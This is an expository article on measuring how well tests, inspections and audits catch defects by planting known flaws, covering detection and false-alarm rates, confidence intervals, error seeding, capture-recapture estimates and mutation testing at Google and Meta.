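# Measuring how well tests and audits detect flaws by planting known ones

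## What planting a known flaw measures

Planting known flaws measures how well a test, inspection or audit finds defects. Someone puts defects into a system on purpose, records what and where they are, and counts how many the test catches. Software engineers do this with small changes to a program's code, safety engineers with faults in running hardware, and AI researchers with language models trained to misbehave in a known way. A defect added like this is a *planted flaw*, and one that arose without anyone planting it is a *native flaw*.

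Planting known flaws is necessary because a test that finds nothing gives the same result whether the system has no flaw or the test can't detect the flaw it has. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every possible input of a function with finitely many inputs shows that it is correct, but few systems are small enough for this. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 statement that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence is therefore slightly too strong, as he knew. For larger systems, a test that finds nothing is some evidence that there is no flaw, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the test would have detected a flaw if there were one.

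*Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes an automatic gate in a release pipeline that was supposed to block any new version of the software that failed its checks. On one run, a database that some of the checks read was not ready. Those checks raised errors, and the gate set them aside as unavailable. It then counted violations among the checks that had produced a result, found none, and passed. Neither of the two checks for false alarms had run, and only six of the eight consistency checks had. Builds kept passing this way for about two weeks. Jeon does not name the system, and nobody outside can inspect it, but the error in the rule is clear without inspection, because any rule that only counts violations will pass even when no check has produced a result.

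### Why counts of tests and lines do not settle it

Jeon made the obvious repair, which was to count the checks that ran and compare them with the checks that should have run, and the gate failed on its next run. This count can reveal missing checks, but it doesn't measure whether the checks that run can detect what they are meant to detect. Later work on the same system found a detector that cleared its threshold by 0.000177 percentage points, and the repaired gate would still have shown it as healthy.

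Programmers have a finer count, *code coverage*, which is the share of a program's lines, branches or methods (named blocks of code) that the tests execute. It has the same weakness. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) gives a small example. A program holds a number that starts at 0, one method adds to it, and another checks whether it is even. The test adds 6 and confirms that the result is even. This executes every line, so coverage is 100%. If someone deletes the contents of the adding method, the number stays at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes.

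They then did the same with 14 open-source Java projects, emptying one method at a time and rerunning every test that executed it. In projects with unit tests, which exercise small pieces of code, a mean of 11% of the methods examined could be emptied without any test failing. With system tests, which run large parts of a program at once, the mean was 35%, and in one project it was 71%. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the exercise on more than 28,000 methods. They found such methods in every project, but judged that developers would not think most of them worth the effort of writing a better test.

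Coverage has some value because a test cannot find a bug in code it never executes, but researchers disagree about how much more it indicates. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 test suites from the tests of five large Java programs. Among suites with equal numbers of tests, they found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and the share of planted faults caught. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, argue that suite size is not a confounding variable and that experimenters should not hold it fixed. In their data on 231 real faults, suites with higher coverage detected more faults. Even if the correlation were strong, 90% coverage would not mean a 90% chance of catching a fault.

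The question matters more now that large language models write tests in bulk. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, examined 101,123 tests from 11 models. The number of tests in a suite had almost no relation to the share of planted faults it caught (a correlation of about 0.03 across all models). Coverage helped to rank the models when they worked from correct code, but became unreliable when that code might already contain the bug, as is the case for most auditors. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found a version of Jeon's problem. Among suites from DeepSeek models, those that ran averaged nearly 100% line coverage, but for 75% to 93% of the classes (units of code), the suite did not run properly.

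### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

What one would like to know is the share of native flaws that a test catches. Nobody can usually compute it, because the denominator is missing: as Chen and colleagues put it, the number of unfound faults in a program is unknowable. Planting supplies a denominator. If an experimenter plants 20 flaws and the test catches 15, the experimenter knows that it missed 5, and knows which. (With further assumptions, the same counts also yield an estimate of how many native flaws remain.)

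Catching planted flaws is not enough by itself, since a test that raised an alarm on everything would catch them all. The experiment therefore also needs *clean controls*, items with no planted flaw. Suppose the experimenter mixes 20 flawed items with 20 clean controls and the test gives these results:

| | Planted flaw | Clean control |
|---|---|---|
| Test reports a flaw | 15 (caught) | 2 (false alarms) |
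| Test reports nothing | 5 (missed) | 18 (correctly passed) |
| Total | 20 | 20 |

The *detection rate*, *d*, is the probability that the test catches a flaw that is present, which medical statisticians call sensitivity. Estimated from the left-hand column, it is 15/20, or 75%. The *false-alarm rate*, *f*, is the probability that the test reports a flaw in a system that has none. Estimated from the right-hand column, it is 2/20, or 10%. A silent result is evidence that a system is sound only if *d* is larger than *f*. A device that raised an alarm at random three times in four would also catch 75% of the planted flaws on average, but its silence would not be evidence that a system is sound. A clean control has no planted flaw but may have a native one, so someone should investigate each apparent false alarm before counting it as an error.

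Both rates are calculated down the columns. Proportions calculated across the rows are misleading because they depend on the mix of flawed and clean items the experimenter chose. Five of the 23 silent results came from flawed items, but the experiment used equal numbers of flawed and clean items. In the field, this proportion would depend on *prevalence*, the share of examined items that contain a flaw, so calculating the probability of a flaw after a clean audit requires including prevalence.

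Many tests give a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and the user chooses the threshold for an alarm. Lowering the threshold can catch more flaws but usually raises more false alarms, so *d* and *f* move together. A common summary across all thresholds is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a plot of *d* against *f*). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen flawed item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose three flawed items score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The flawed item scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. With a threshold of 0.65, this test catches two of the three flaws and raises no false alarms; with 0.35, it catches all three and raises one. The AUROC is the same in both cases, so it cannot replace reporting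 *d* and *f* at the threshold an auditor will actually use.

A single detection rate can also hide differences between kinds of flaws. Suppose that 10 of the 20 planted flaws were crude and the test caught all of them, while the other 10 were subtle and it caught 5. The overall rate is 75%, but the test caught 100% of the crude flaws and 50% of the subtle ones, and a different mix would have produced a different overall rate. A careful experimenter therefore reports a separate rate for each *flaw class*, a group of flaws of the same kind.

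### How uncertain a measured rate is

Fifteen out of 20 is an estimate from a small sample. If each planted flaw is an independent trial with the same chance *d* of being caught, the probability of catching exactly *k* out of *n* follows the binomial formula:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} d^k (1-d)^{n-k}$$

The exact 95% confidence interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, contains the values of *d* that are compatible with the result. If the true rate were 50.9%, the test would catch 15 or more of 20 flaws only 2.5% of the time, and at any lower rate it would do so even less often. If the true rate were 91.3%, the test would catch 15 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from about 51% to 91%, so the result is roughly consistent with both a test that misses half of all flaws and a test that misses one in eleven.

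A more familiar method takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 56% to 94%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method works poorly for small samples. In simulations with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. When a test catches every item, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even if there were only 20 items. The exact method never falls below its stated 95%, but its intervals tend to be wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that gives 53% to 89% in this example. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also found that the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian one, did best on simulated yes-or-no data. The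 exact interval still has an advantage for audits, because overstating a detection rate is generally more dangerous than understating it.

Now suppose the test had caught all 20. The estimated miss rate is zero, but how high could the true miss rate, *m*, be? The chance of catching 20 in a row is (1 − *m*)²⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. With one-sided 95% confidence, then, the test might still miss about one flaw in seven. (The bound is one-sided because a miss rate cannot be lower than zero, so the whole 5% goes to the upper end. The two-sided exact interval, with 2.5% at each end, reaches 16.8%.)

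A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. For small *m*, the logarithm of (1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so *m* is roughly 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*, and for 20 flaws it gives 15%. It overstates the bound a little in small samples. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a direct formula instead, partly because it works at any confidence level and not only at 95%. Either way, the numbers needed are sobering:

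| Planted flaws, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate (one-sided 95%) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The rule of three is best known from drug safety, where *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. If none of *n* patients in a trial suffers a given side effect, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that before interpreting a report of zero events, readers should ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. If doctors overlook a side effect, the trial can report zero events even though some occurred. Planted flaws avoid this problem because the event being counted is a miss, and the experimenter can identify every miss from the record of what was planted.

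### Three assumptions

A confidence interval for a measured detection rate accounts only for sampling error. Using that rate to interpret a real audit requires three further assumptions, and a larger sample helps only with the last.

Applying the test's 75% detection rate to native flaws assumes that they resemble the planted ones. If native flaws are subtler, or sit in places where nobody thought to plant anything, the rate for them may be much lower. Niedermayr and colleagues emptied whole methods, which is about as crude as a software fault can be, and a test that catches this may well miss a wrong comparison sign in the same method. They therefore treat the share of code that passes their check as an upper bound on the chance of catching a new fault. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, start from the same problem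 as Chen and colleagues, which is that the full set of real faults is usually unknowable. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether planted faults can stand in for real ones, and the answer may differ between fields.

*The testers behave as they normally would.* An inspector who knows that someone has hidden a flaw has more reason than usual to keep looking. Developers who know which flaws the experimenter tends to plant can tune their tests to catch those. Even a fully automatic test may perform differently outside the experiment. Jeon's gate lost some of its ability to detect flaws because a database was not ready in one environment, and a detection rate measured where the database was running would not have applied there.

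*The sample is large enough.* Each flaw class needs enough independent flaws, which is a stricter requirement than a large total. In the example with 10 crude and 10 subtle flaws, the exact interval for the subtle ones runs from 19% to 81%. Bowyer and colleagues show that intervals come out wrong when they ignore clusters of related items, and planted flaws cluster easily because one template can quickly produce many. Suppose the 20 flaws are really 4 templates with 5 near-identical copies of each, and the test catches either all the copies of a template or none. Catching all 20 then amounts to 4 successes, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 14% to 53%.

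## Estimating how many flaws remain from the planted ones found

The counts from a planting experiment can also give a rough estimate of how many native flaws a test missed. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed this for software in an internal memorandum, and programmers call his method *error seeding* or *fault seeding*. Richards (1974), in *Computer Software*, dates the memorandum to 1970, but Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, dates it to 1972, which fits the memorandum's report number, FSC-72-6015.

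The method comes from counting animals, as Polytechnic Institute of New York's *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* explains. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back, then later catches 60 fish, 15 of them marked. Marked fish make up a quarter of the second catch, so they probably make up about a quarter of the fish in the lake, which would then hold about 400. This calculation is called the *Lincoln-Petersen estimator*. Frederick Lincoln described it in 1930, and Johannes Petersen had used marked animals in a similar way before him.

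In error seeding, the planted flaws take the place of the marked fish. Let *S* be the number of planted flaws and *s* the number of them that the test finds. Let *n* be the number of native flaws it finds and *T* the unknown total of native flaws. If native flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the test should find about the same share of each, so *n*/*T* ≈ *s*/*S*. Rearranging gives

$$T \approx n \times \frac{S}{s}$$

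If an audit finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, its detection rate is 75%. If it also finds 30 native flaws, dividing 30 by that rate gives an estimated total of 30 × 20/15 = 40 native flaws, so about 10 remain.

The estimate is less precise than it looks. The exact interval for that rate is 51% to 91%, and dividing 30 by each end gives a total of between 33 and 59 native flaws. Between 3 and 29 could therefore remain, and the range would be wider if it also allowed for luck in how many native flaws the test found.

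Small samples also push the estimate up on average, because a chance shortfall in *s* raises it by more than an equal excess lowers it. In an example from the Polytechnic Institute of New York report, a programmer finds 25 errors in a program with 20 marked ones. If 5 of the 25 are marked, the estimated total, including marked errors, is 100. With 4 it is 125, and with 6 it is 83. A standard correction adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result, which removes nearly all of this bias if the test is very likely to find at least one marked error. It changes the estimate of 40 native flaws to 39.4. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, passes on a warning that the average number of marked errors among those found should exceed 20, which requires planting more than 20.

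A much larger error arises if the test catches 75% of planted flaws but only 40% of native ones. The 30 native flaws it found then came from a total of 75, so 45 remain instead of 10. Pfleeger suggests copying the planted flaws from records of similar past projects, but adds that seemingly similar projects may differ in unexpected ways. People most want the estimate late in development. Farr thinks nobody can check whether planted flaws match native ones, least of all at that stage, when programmers have removed the easy errors and only very subtle ones are left.

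### When the test finds no native flaws

The formula fails when the test finds no real flaws (*n* = 0), because the estimate is then 0 whether the test caught all 20 planted flaws or only one. The corrected version gives 0 even if the test caught none of the planted flaws.

Mills had a separate procedure that covers this case, which Richards describes under the name *Assert, Insert and Test*. The tester asserts that the program has at most *N* native flaws, inserts *S* planted ones, and tests until all *S* have been found. If the tester also finds more than *N* native flaws along the way, the assertion is false. Otherwise, the tester accepts the assertion and reports a confidence figure, which is the probability that the procedure would have rejected the assertion if it had been false.

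The simplest claim is that there are no native flaws. Suppose there is one, exactly as easy to find as the *S* planted ones. If the tester kept going, the *S* + 1 flaws would turn up in a random order, each equally likely to come last. The tester stops at the last planted flaw, so misses the native one only if it comes last, which has probability 1/(*S* + 1). With ten planted flaws this is 1/11, so the confidence is 10/11, or 91%. Pfleeger calculates that meeting a contract's requirement of 98% confidence would take 49 planted flaws, all of them found.

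The same reasoning covers the assertion that there are at most *N* native flaws. The hardest case to expose is the one where the assertion is only just false, with *N* + 1 native flaws. The tester then has to find every one of them before stopping, and fails if any native flaw comes after the last planted one. This happens exactly when the last of the *S* + *N* + 1 flaws is native, which has probability (*N* + 1)/(*S* + *N* + 1). The confidence is therefore

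$$C = 1 - \frac{N+1}{S+N+1} = \frac{S}{S+N+1}$$

Richards prints this version, with plus signs throughout. Pfleeger's worked example has *S* − 0 + 1 in the denominator, which gives the same result because *N* is zero. But a minus sign cannot be right in general, because with ten planted flaws and *N* = 4 it would give a confidence of 10/7, or 143%, instead of the correct 10/15, or 67%.

Confidence falls as *N* rises, even though "at most four" is a weaker claim than "none", because the formula describes a rule fixed in advance. Under that rule, the tester rejects "at most four" only after finding five native flaws, which is harder than finding one. A tester who has found no native flaws can draw a stronger conclusion than the formula gives. With ten planted flaws, the chance that two native flaws would both be found after the last planted one is only 1/66, so finding all ten planted flaws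 and no native ones is stronger evidence against two native flaws than against one.

Waiting for the last planted flaw can take a long time, and Richards gives a version of Mills's confidence formula for a tester who decides in advance to stop after finding *j* of the *S* planted flaws. For the assertion that there are no native flaws, the formula simplifies to *j*/(*S* + 1). Stopping at the 15th of 20 planted flaws gives a confidence of 15/21, or 71%, whereas the measured detection rate is 15/20, or 75%. Mills's confidence is therefore just the detection rate with one added to the denominator, and it does not allow for sampling error in that rate.

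Pfleeger mistakenly describes 95% confidence that a program is free of faults as a 95% probability that it has none. If testing finds all ten planted flaws and no native ones, the confidence is 91%, whether the program was almost certainly flawless beforehand or almost certainly not. The probability that the program is flawless also depends on how common flaws are in such programs.

### Two inspectors and no planted flaws

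Planting flaws that resemble native ones is hard, so people looked for a way to avoid it. Two inspectors can search the same material independently, and each one's findings can serve as the marked sample for measuring the other. The Polytechnic report credits M. Hyman with suggesting this for software. The mathematician George Pólya published the same idea for proofreaders in 1975 (Klazar, 2025, *Cardinalities in proofreading*). If one proofreader finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* errors are on both lists, the total number of errors is roughly *ab*/*c*.

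In Pfleeger's example, one group of testers finds 25 faults and another finds 30, with 15 in common. The first group found 15 of the second group's 30, so it seems to catch about half of all faults. Its 25 faults should then be about half of the total, so the estimated total is 50. Between them the groups found 40 different faults, so about 10 remain.

Farr objects that few organisations can afford two teams for the same program. The Polytechnic report partly answers this by pointing out that if the errors need fixing anyway, the only wasted work is on those that both people find. It estimates that for a program with about 150 errors, each person would need to find about 45 for the estimate to be typically off by 30, and about 13 of those would be found by both.

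If both inspectors find nothing, this method can't produce an estimate, because the formula gives 0 × 0/0, which is undefined. Their agreement doesn't show that there are no flaws either, since two inspectors who are both unable to find a flaw will also agree perfectly.

### How unequal difficulty biases the count

The formula for two inspectors also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some are easier than others, both inspectors tend to find the easy ones. Their lists then overlap more than they should, which makes each inspector look more thorough than they are, and the estimate comes out too low. The Polytechnic report gives an invented program with 2,000 errors:

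| Errors | True number | Found by first | Found by second | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,200 | 400 | 480 | 160 | 1,200 |
| Medium | 600 | 60 | 100 | 10 | 600 |
| Hard | 200 | 40 | 0 | 0 | none |
| All together | 2,000 | 500 | 580 | 170 | 1,706 |

Here the estimate is exactly right for the easy errors and for the medium errors when each group is estimated separately, but combining all the errors gives 500 × 580/170, or 1,706, which is 15% too low. Separating the errors by difficulty helps only in groups where both people find some, and the second person found no hard errors.

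The size of the bias follows from the chances of finding each flaw. Let *p* and *q* be the first and second inspectors' chances of finding a given flaw, with averages *p̄* and *q̄* over all *T* flaws. If the inspectors work independently, the expected overlap is *T* times the average of *pq*, which equals *p̄q̄* plus the covariance of *p* and *q*. Putting the expected counts into *ab*/*c* gives

$$\text{estimate} \approx T \times \frac{\bar{p}\,\bar{q}}{\bar{p}\,\bar{q} + \text{cov}(p,q)}$$

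When the same flaws are easy for both inspectors to find, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. When flaws that are easy for one are hard for the other, for example because the inspectors use different techniques, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. An estimate may look right only because these two biases happened to cancel.

Planted flaws can avoid this problem if they have the same mix of difficulty as the native ones. In a second version of the example, the program contains 100 planted errors, of which 60 are easy, 30 medium and 10 hard, the same proportions as in the whole program. A single tester finds 580 errors, including 29 planted ones. The estimated total is 580 × 100/29, or exactly 2,000, even though the tester found no hard errors. But whoever plants the errors must already know the mix. If the planted errors are too easy on average, the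 estimate will again be too low.

Statisticians have developed several models that relax the assumption of equal difficulty. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which uses them to predict the total number of bugs when many outside workers test a program, describes four types of model. The simplest treats all bugs and all workers as alike, the second lets only the bugs differ, the third lets only the workers differ, and the fourth lets both differ. A common estimator for bugs of unequal difficulty is the *jackknife*, which uses the number of flaws that only one inspector found, since a large number suggests that there are others nobody found. With *k* inspectors, its simplest form is the number of different flaws found plus (*k* − 1)/*k* times the number that only one inspector found.

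With two inspectors, this correction is too small to fix a bad estimate, because the result can never exceed one and a half times the number found. In the example with 2,000 errors, the two inspectors found 910 different errors, 740 of which appeared on only one list. The jackknife gives 910 + 370 = 1,280, which is further from the true total than the 1,706 from the ordinary formula.

### Tests on software inspections

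In a software inspection, several people read a document or a piece of code and list its defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the introduction of these estimators to inspections to 1992. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* compared the estimates with the actual number of defects and was, by its own account, the first study of software to do so. The estimates tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors. *A Comprehensive Evaluation*, which also used data from actual inspections, found that no model was accurate enough with too few inspectors. It recommended the jackknife, as did most of the evaluations that Ahrefors and colleagues reviewed. Their review also noted a lack of experience with using the estimates in practice.

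In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam likewise attribute the low estimates to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. Adjusting the estimate by a factor based on past experience improved it in their experiment. But that factor has to come from earlier inspections where someone knew the true number of defects, so the adjustment again requires known flaws.

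Results are less consistent for native defects, meaning those nobody planted. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* (2008) used two successive inspections of real requirements documents from a university course. The estimates were too low after the first inspection and too high after the second, so a fixed upward correction would have improved the first estimates but worsened the later ones.

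## Mutation analysis of test suites

*Mutation analysis* creates flaws by fixed rules, whereas error seeding depends on a person inventing flaws that resemble native ones. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change to the code, and counts how many of these copies (*mutants*) a set of tests can distinguish from the original. Budd (1980), in *Mutation Analysis of Program Test Data*, credits the idea to his thesis adviser, Richard Lipton. Researchers mostly use mutation analysis to compare testing techniques, including fuzzers, which feed programs large numbers of random inputs. Some large companies now use it to show developers where tests are missing.

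### The procedure

The tester first chooses *mutation operators*, which are rules for changing code. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale*, list the five that Google uses, with results from almost 17 million mutants:

| Operator | Example | Share of mutants | Share that survived the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a statement or block | `log(x);` disappears | 68.0% | 12.7% |
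| Insert a unary operator | `b` becomes `!b` (not b) | 18.5% | 9.6% |
| Replace a logical connector | `a && b` (a and b) becomes `a` | 7.7% | 16.3% |
| Replace a comparison | `a > b` becomes `a >= b` | 4.0% | 14.7% |
| Replace an arithmetic operator | `a + b` becomes `a - b` | 1.8% | 13.5% |

The set of mutation operators most popular in research has one that inserts absolute values instead of one that deletes statements. Google dropped the absolute-value operator because it mostly applied to times and counts, which are never negative.

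The tool then applies the operators to the code, making one mutant per change, and runs the tests on each mutant. If any test fails, the tests have *killed* the mutant; otherwise it has *survived*. The tester counts the killed mutants and inspects the survivors. Each survivor is evidence of either a gap in the tests or a change that doesn't affect the program's behavior.

Parsai and Demeyer (2017), in *Dynamic Mutant Subsumption Analysis using LittleDarwin*, use a short method that multiplies two whole numbers by repeated addition:

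```
int multiply(int a, int b) {
    int i, result = 0;
    if (b < 0) {
        a *= -1;
        b *= -1;
    }
    for (i = 0; i < b; i++)
        result += a;
    return result;
}
```

The loop adds *a* to a running total *b* times. It can't run a negative number of times, so if *b* is negative, the method first flips the sign of both numbers, which leaves their product unchanged. The table shows what five of the mutants return for three inputs, with wrong answers in bold.

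| Mutant | Change | multiply(0, −3), should be 0 | multiply(4, 3), should be 12 | multiply(4, −3), should be −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | `b < 0` becomes `b >= 0` | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| B | `a *= -1` becomes `a *= 1` | 0 | 12 | **12** |
| C | `b *= -1` becomes `b *= 1` | 0 | 12 | **0** |
| D | `result += a` becomes `result -= a` | 0 | **−12** | **12** |
| E | `a *= -1` becomes `a /= -1` | 0 | 12 | −12 |

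No test can kill mutant E, because dividing by −1 gives the same result as multiplying by −1. It is an *equivalent mutant*, and the *mutation score* leaves it out:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants killed}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}$$

A test that checks only multiply(0, −3) kills none of the four mutants and scores 0%. Checking multiply(4, 3) kills A and D, for a score of 50%. Checking multiply(4, −3) kills all four, for a score of 100%.

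The mutation score is a detection rate only for small changes of the chosen kinds. The original program is the clean control. Testers normally require every test to pass on it before they start, so the false-alarm rate there is zero by construction.

### What a test must do to kill a mutant

The call multiply(0, −3) executes every line of the method, so its coverage is 100%, but it kills none of the mutants. A test kills a mutant only if it reaches the changed code, the change corrupts the program's state (the values it holds), the corruption carries through to the output, and the test checks that output.

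A test can fail at any of these points. With multiply(4, 3), *b* is positive, so the program skips the sign flips and never reaches the changes in B and C. With multiply(0, −3), it reaches the change in B, but *a* is zero whether or not its sign flips, so the state is correct. The same call does corrupt the state in C, because *b* stays at −3 when it should become 3. The loop then runs zero times instead of adding 0 three times, but the total is 0 either way, so the error never reaches the output. The call multiply(4, −3) produces a wrong answer on all four killable mutants, but a test that checked only that the answer was even would kill none of them.

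In an example from Petrović and colleagues, a function copies data into a buffer and returns it. The tests never checked the buffer's contents, so they still passed when the tool deleted the line that copied the data.

A more lenient version, *weak mutation testing*, requires only that the change corrupt the program's state. By this standard, the test multiply(0, −3) would kill A and C and score 50%, although its output is correct on every mutant. Anyone comparing published scores therefore needs to know which version each study used.

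### The two founding assumptions

Most mistakes that people make are unlike swapping a plus for a minus. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) relied on two assumptions to connect such artificial changes to real mistakes.

One assumption behind mutation analysis is the *competent programmer hypothesis*, which holds that programmers write programs that are nearly correct. Testers can rarely try every possible input, so they need some such assumption to conclude that a program is correct. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues reason in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* that if the programmer was competent and understood the task, an incorrect program is at least "close" to a correct one. The tests then only have to rule out programs similar to the one being tested.

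The other is the *coupling effect*. DeMillo and colleagues claim that tests that uncover simple errors often also uncover much more complex ones. If so, a tester does not need to plant complex faults, which are far too numerous to try.

"In many cases" is an important qualification. A test suite that consists only of multiply(4, −3) has a mutation score of 100%, so it catches mistakes B and D when each occurs alone. But suppose a programmer makes both, failing to flip the sign of *a* and subtracting instead of adding. When *b* is negative, the two errors cancel out, so multiply(4, −3) correctly returns −12 and the suite passes, even though multiply(4, 3) now wrongly returns −12. Only experiments on real faults can establish how often this happens.

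### Equivalent and redundant mutants

Equivalent mutants make tests look worse than they are. If the tester had not recognised E as equivalent, even perfect tests could have scored no more than 4/5, or 80%. Equivalent mutants are hard to recognise in a large program, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs always behave alike. The tester has to inspect surviving mutants by hand or accept that an unknown part of the shortfall comes from equivalent mutants rather than weak tests.

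Tools can still filter out some kinds of equivalent mutants. In one example from Petrović and colleagues, a program checks whether a collection's size equals 0, and the mutant checks whether it is 0 or less. A size is never negative, so both checks always give the same result. In another, the mutant removes a cache of stored results, which makes the program slower but leaves its answers the same.

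Redundant mutants usually make tests look better than they are. In the multiplication method, the same inputs kill B and C, and all of those inputs also kill A and D. Some other inputs kill only A and D. B alone therefore provides all the information in the set. Researchers say that B *subsumes* the other three mutants because any test that kills B also kills them.

The choice of mutants greatly affects the score. The test multiply(4, 3) scores 50% when all four killable mutants are counted but 0% when only B is, and the 0% better reflects the test's lack of negative numbers. If the tool had generated ten more mutants as easy to kill as D, the same test would have scored 12/14, or 86%. Planting many near-identical copies of one flaw causes the same problem.

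Many researchers therefore calculate the score from *subsuming mutants*. They keep only the mutants that no other mutant subsumes, and just one from each group killed by the same tests. These mutants tend to be subtler than the rest. In Parsai and Demeyer's example from a real program, the original code checks whether the next character equals −1. One mutant reverses the check, which disrupts almost every input, while another changes −1 to +1, which changes the result for only two values. Any input that kills the +1 mutant also kills the reversed one, so only the +1 mutant is kept.

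Establishing true subsumption requires knowing how the mutants behave on every possible input. In practice, researchers use *dynamic subsumption*, in which one mutant subsumes another if every test in an existing set that kills the first also kills the second. The result depends on that set. If the only available test were multiply(4, −3), it would kill A, B, C and D, and they would all seem interchangeable. A tester who kept only A would then give multiply(4, 3) a score of 100%.

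Even in a well-chosen set, most mutants don't lead to tests that reveal the program's real fault. *Selecting Fault Revealing Mutants* (Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues, 2018) reports that only 2% of killable mutants led to such tests, compared with 17% of subsuming mutants. The paper also cites earlier findings that the number of faults found rises markedly only once the mutation score is high, so a rise from 40% to 50% may do little to improve fault detection.

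### Cost and code review at Google

Mutation analysis takes a lot of computing and human time because every mutant is another program to build and test, and a person may need several minutes to deal with each mutant that survives the tests. At the time of the study, Google had about 2 billion lines of code and ran more than 500 million tests a day, so Petrović and colleagues considered it infeasible even to calculate a mutation score for the whole codebase.

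Google's tool instead runs when a developer submits a code change for review. It mutates only changed lines that some test executes, and makes at most one mutant per line. It also skips code that developers rarely want to test, such as logging and timeouts. In a random sample of 5,000 changes, the traditional method would have produced a median of 820 mutants per change. Allowing only one mutant per line reduced the median to 77, and also skipping uninteresting code reduced it to 7. The tool then shows some of the surviving mutants to the developer and the reviewers, who can click "Please fix" or "Not useful".

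Skipping uninteresting code made the biggest difference to developers, who at first judged 85% of the mutants they saw to be unproductive. Many of these could be killed, but only by tests that nobody should write. For example, one mutant changed the initial capacity of a list from 64 to 16, and a test that killed it would break whenever someone adjusted this harmless detail. As the engineers added rules to suppress such mutants, the share judged productive rose from 15% to 89%. These figures are based on feedback on only about 3% of the 2.1 million mutants shown to developers.

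Existing tests killed 87.5% of the mutants that Google's tool generated. Petrović and colleagues point out that this is not a mutation score, because the tool never generates most of the possible mutants. They also tested a version that chooses operators by how often similar mutants had survived and proved useful in the past, which raised the survival rate by more than 40%. The same tests would look worse under that version, so mutants selected to find gaps in tests are a poor basis for estimating a detection rate.

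In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, the same group (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) studied the long-term effects of mutation testing. They followed almost 15 million mutants over six years and compared the files involved with a sample from projects that used only coverage. The more often developers had seen mutants in a file, the more test code they changed along with it (a rank correlation of 0.9), while the coverage group showed a weak trend in the opposite direction. New mutants in those files also became less likely to survive. Projects chose whether to take part, so teams that already cared about testing may be overrepresented. The researchers checked whether larger code changes or a push for coverage could explain the result, and found that neither could.

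They also tested whether Google's shortcut of using one mutant per line is enough. On more than 90% of the lines with several mutants, the tests killed either all of them or none. This justifies the shortcut, but it also means that a conventional score based on every possible mutant contains far fewer independent trials than mutants.

### Mutants written by language models

Fixed operators produce generic mistakes, whereas a language model can write mutants that resemble a particular kind of bug. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) did this for privacy in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B an earlier privacy fault and asked it to write similar bugs into other code. The system kept mutants that the existing tests missed and prompted the model to judge whether each one behaved differently from the original. It then prompted the model for a test that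 would pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

Across 10,795 classes, this produced 9,095 mutants that survived the existing tests, and eventually 571 new tests. Almost half of the new tests (277) executed no new lines, so a tool that selected tests only by coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed. Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they judged only 36% relevant. Acceptance varied from 56% at WhatsApp to 90% at Messenger. Foster and colleagues think this may reflect team culture more than the quality of the tests.

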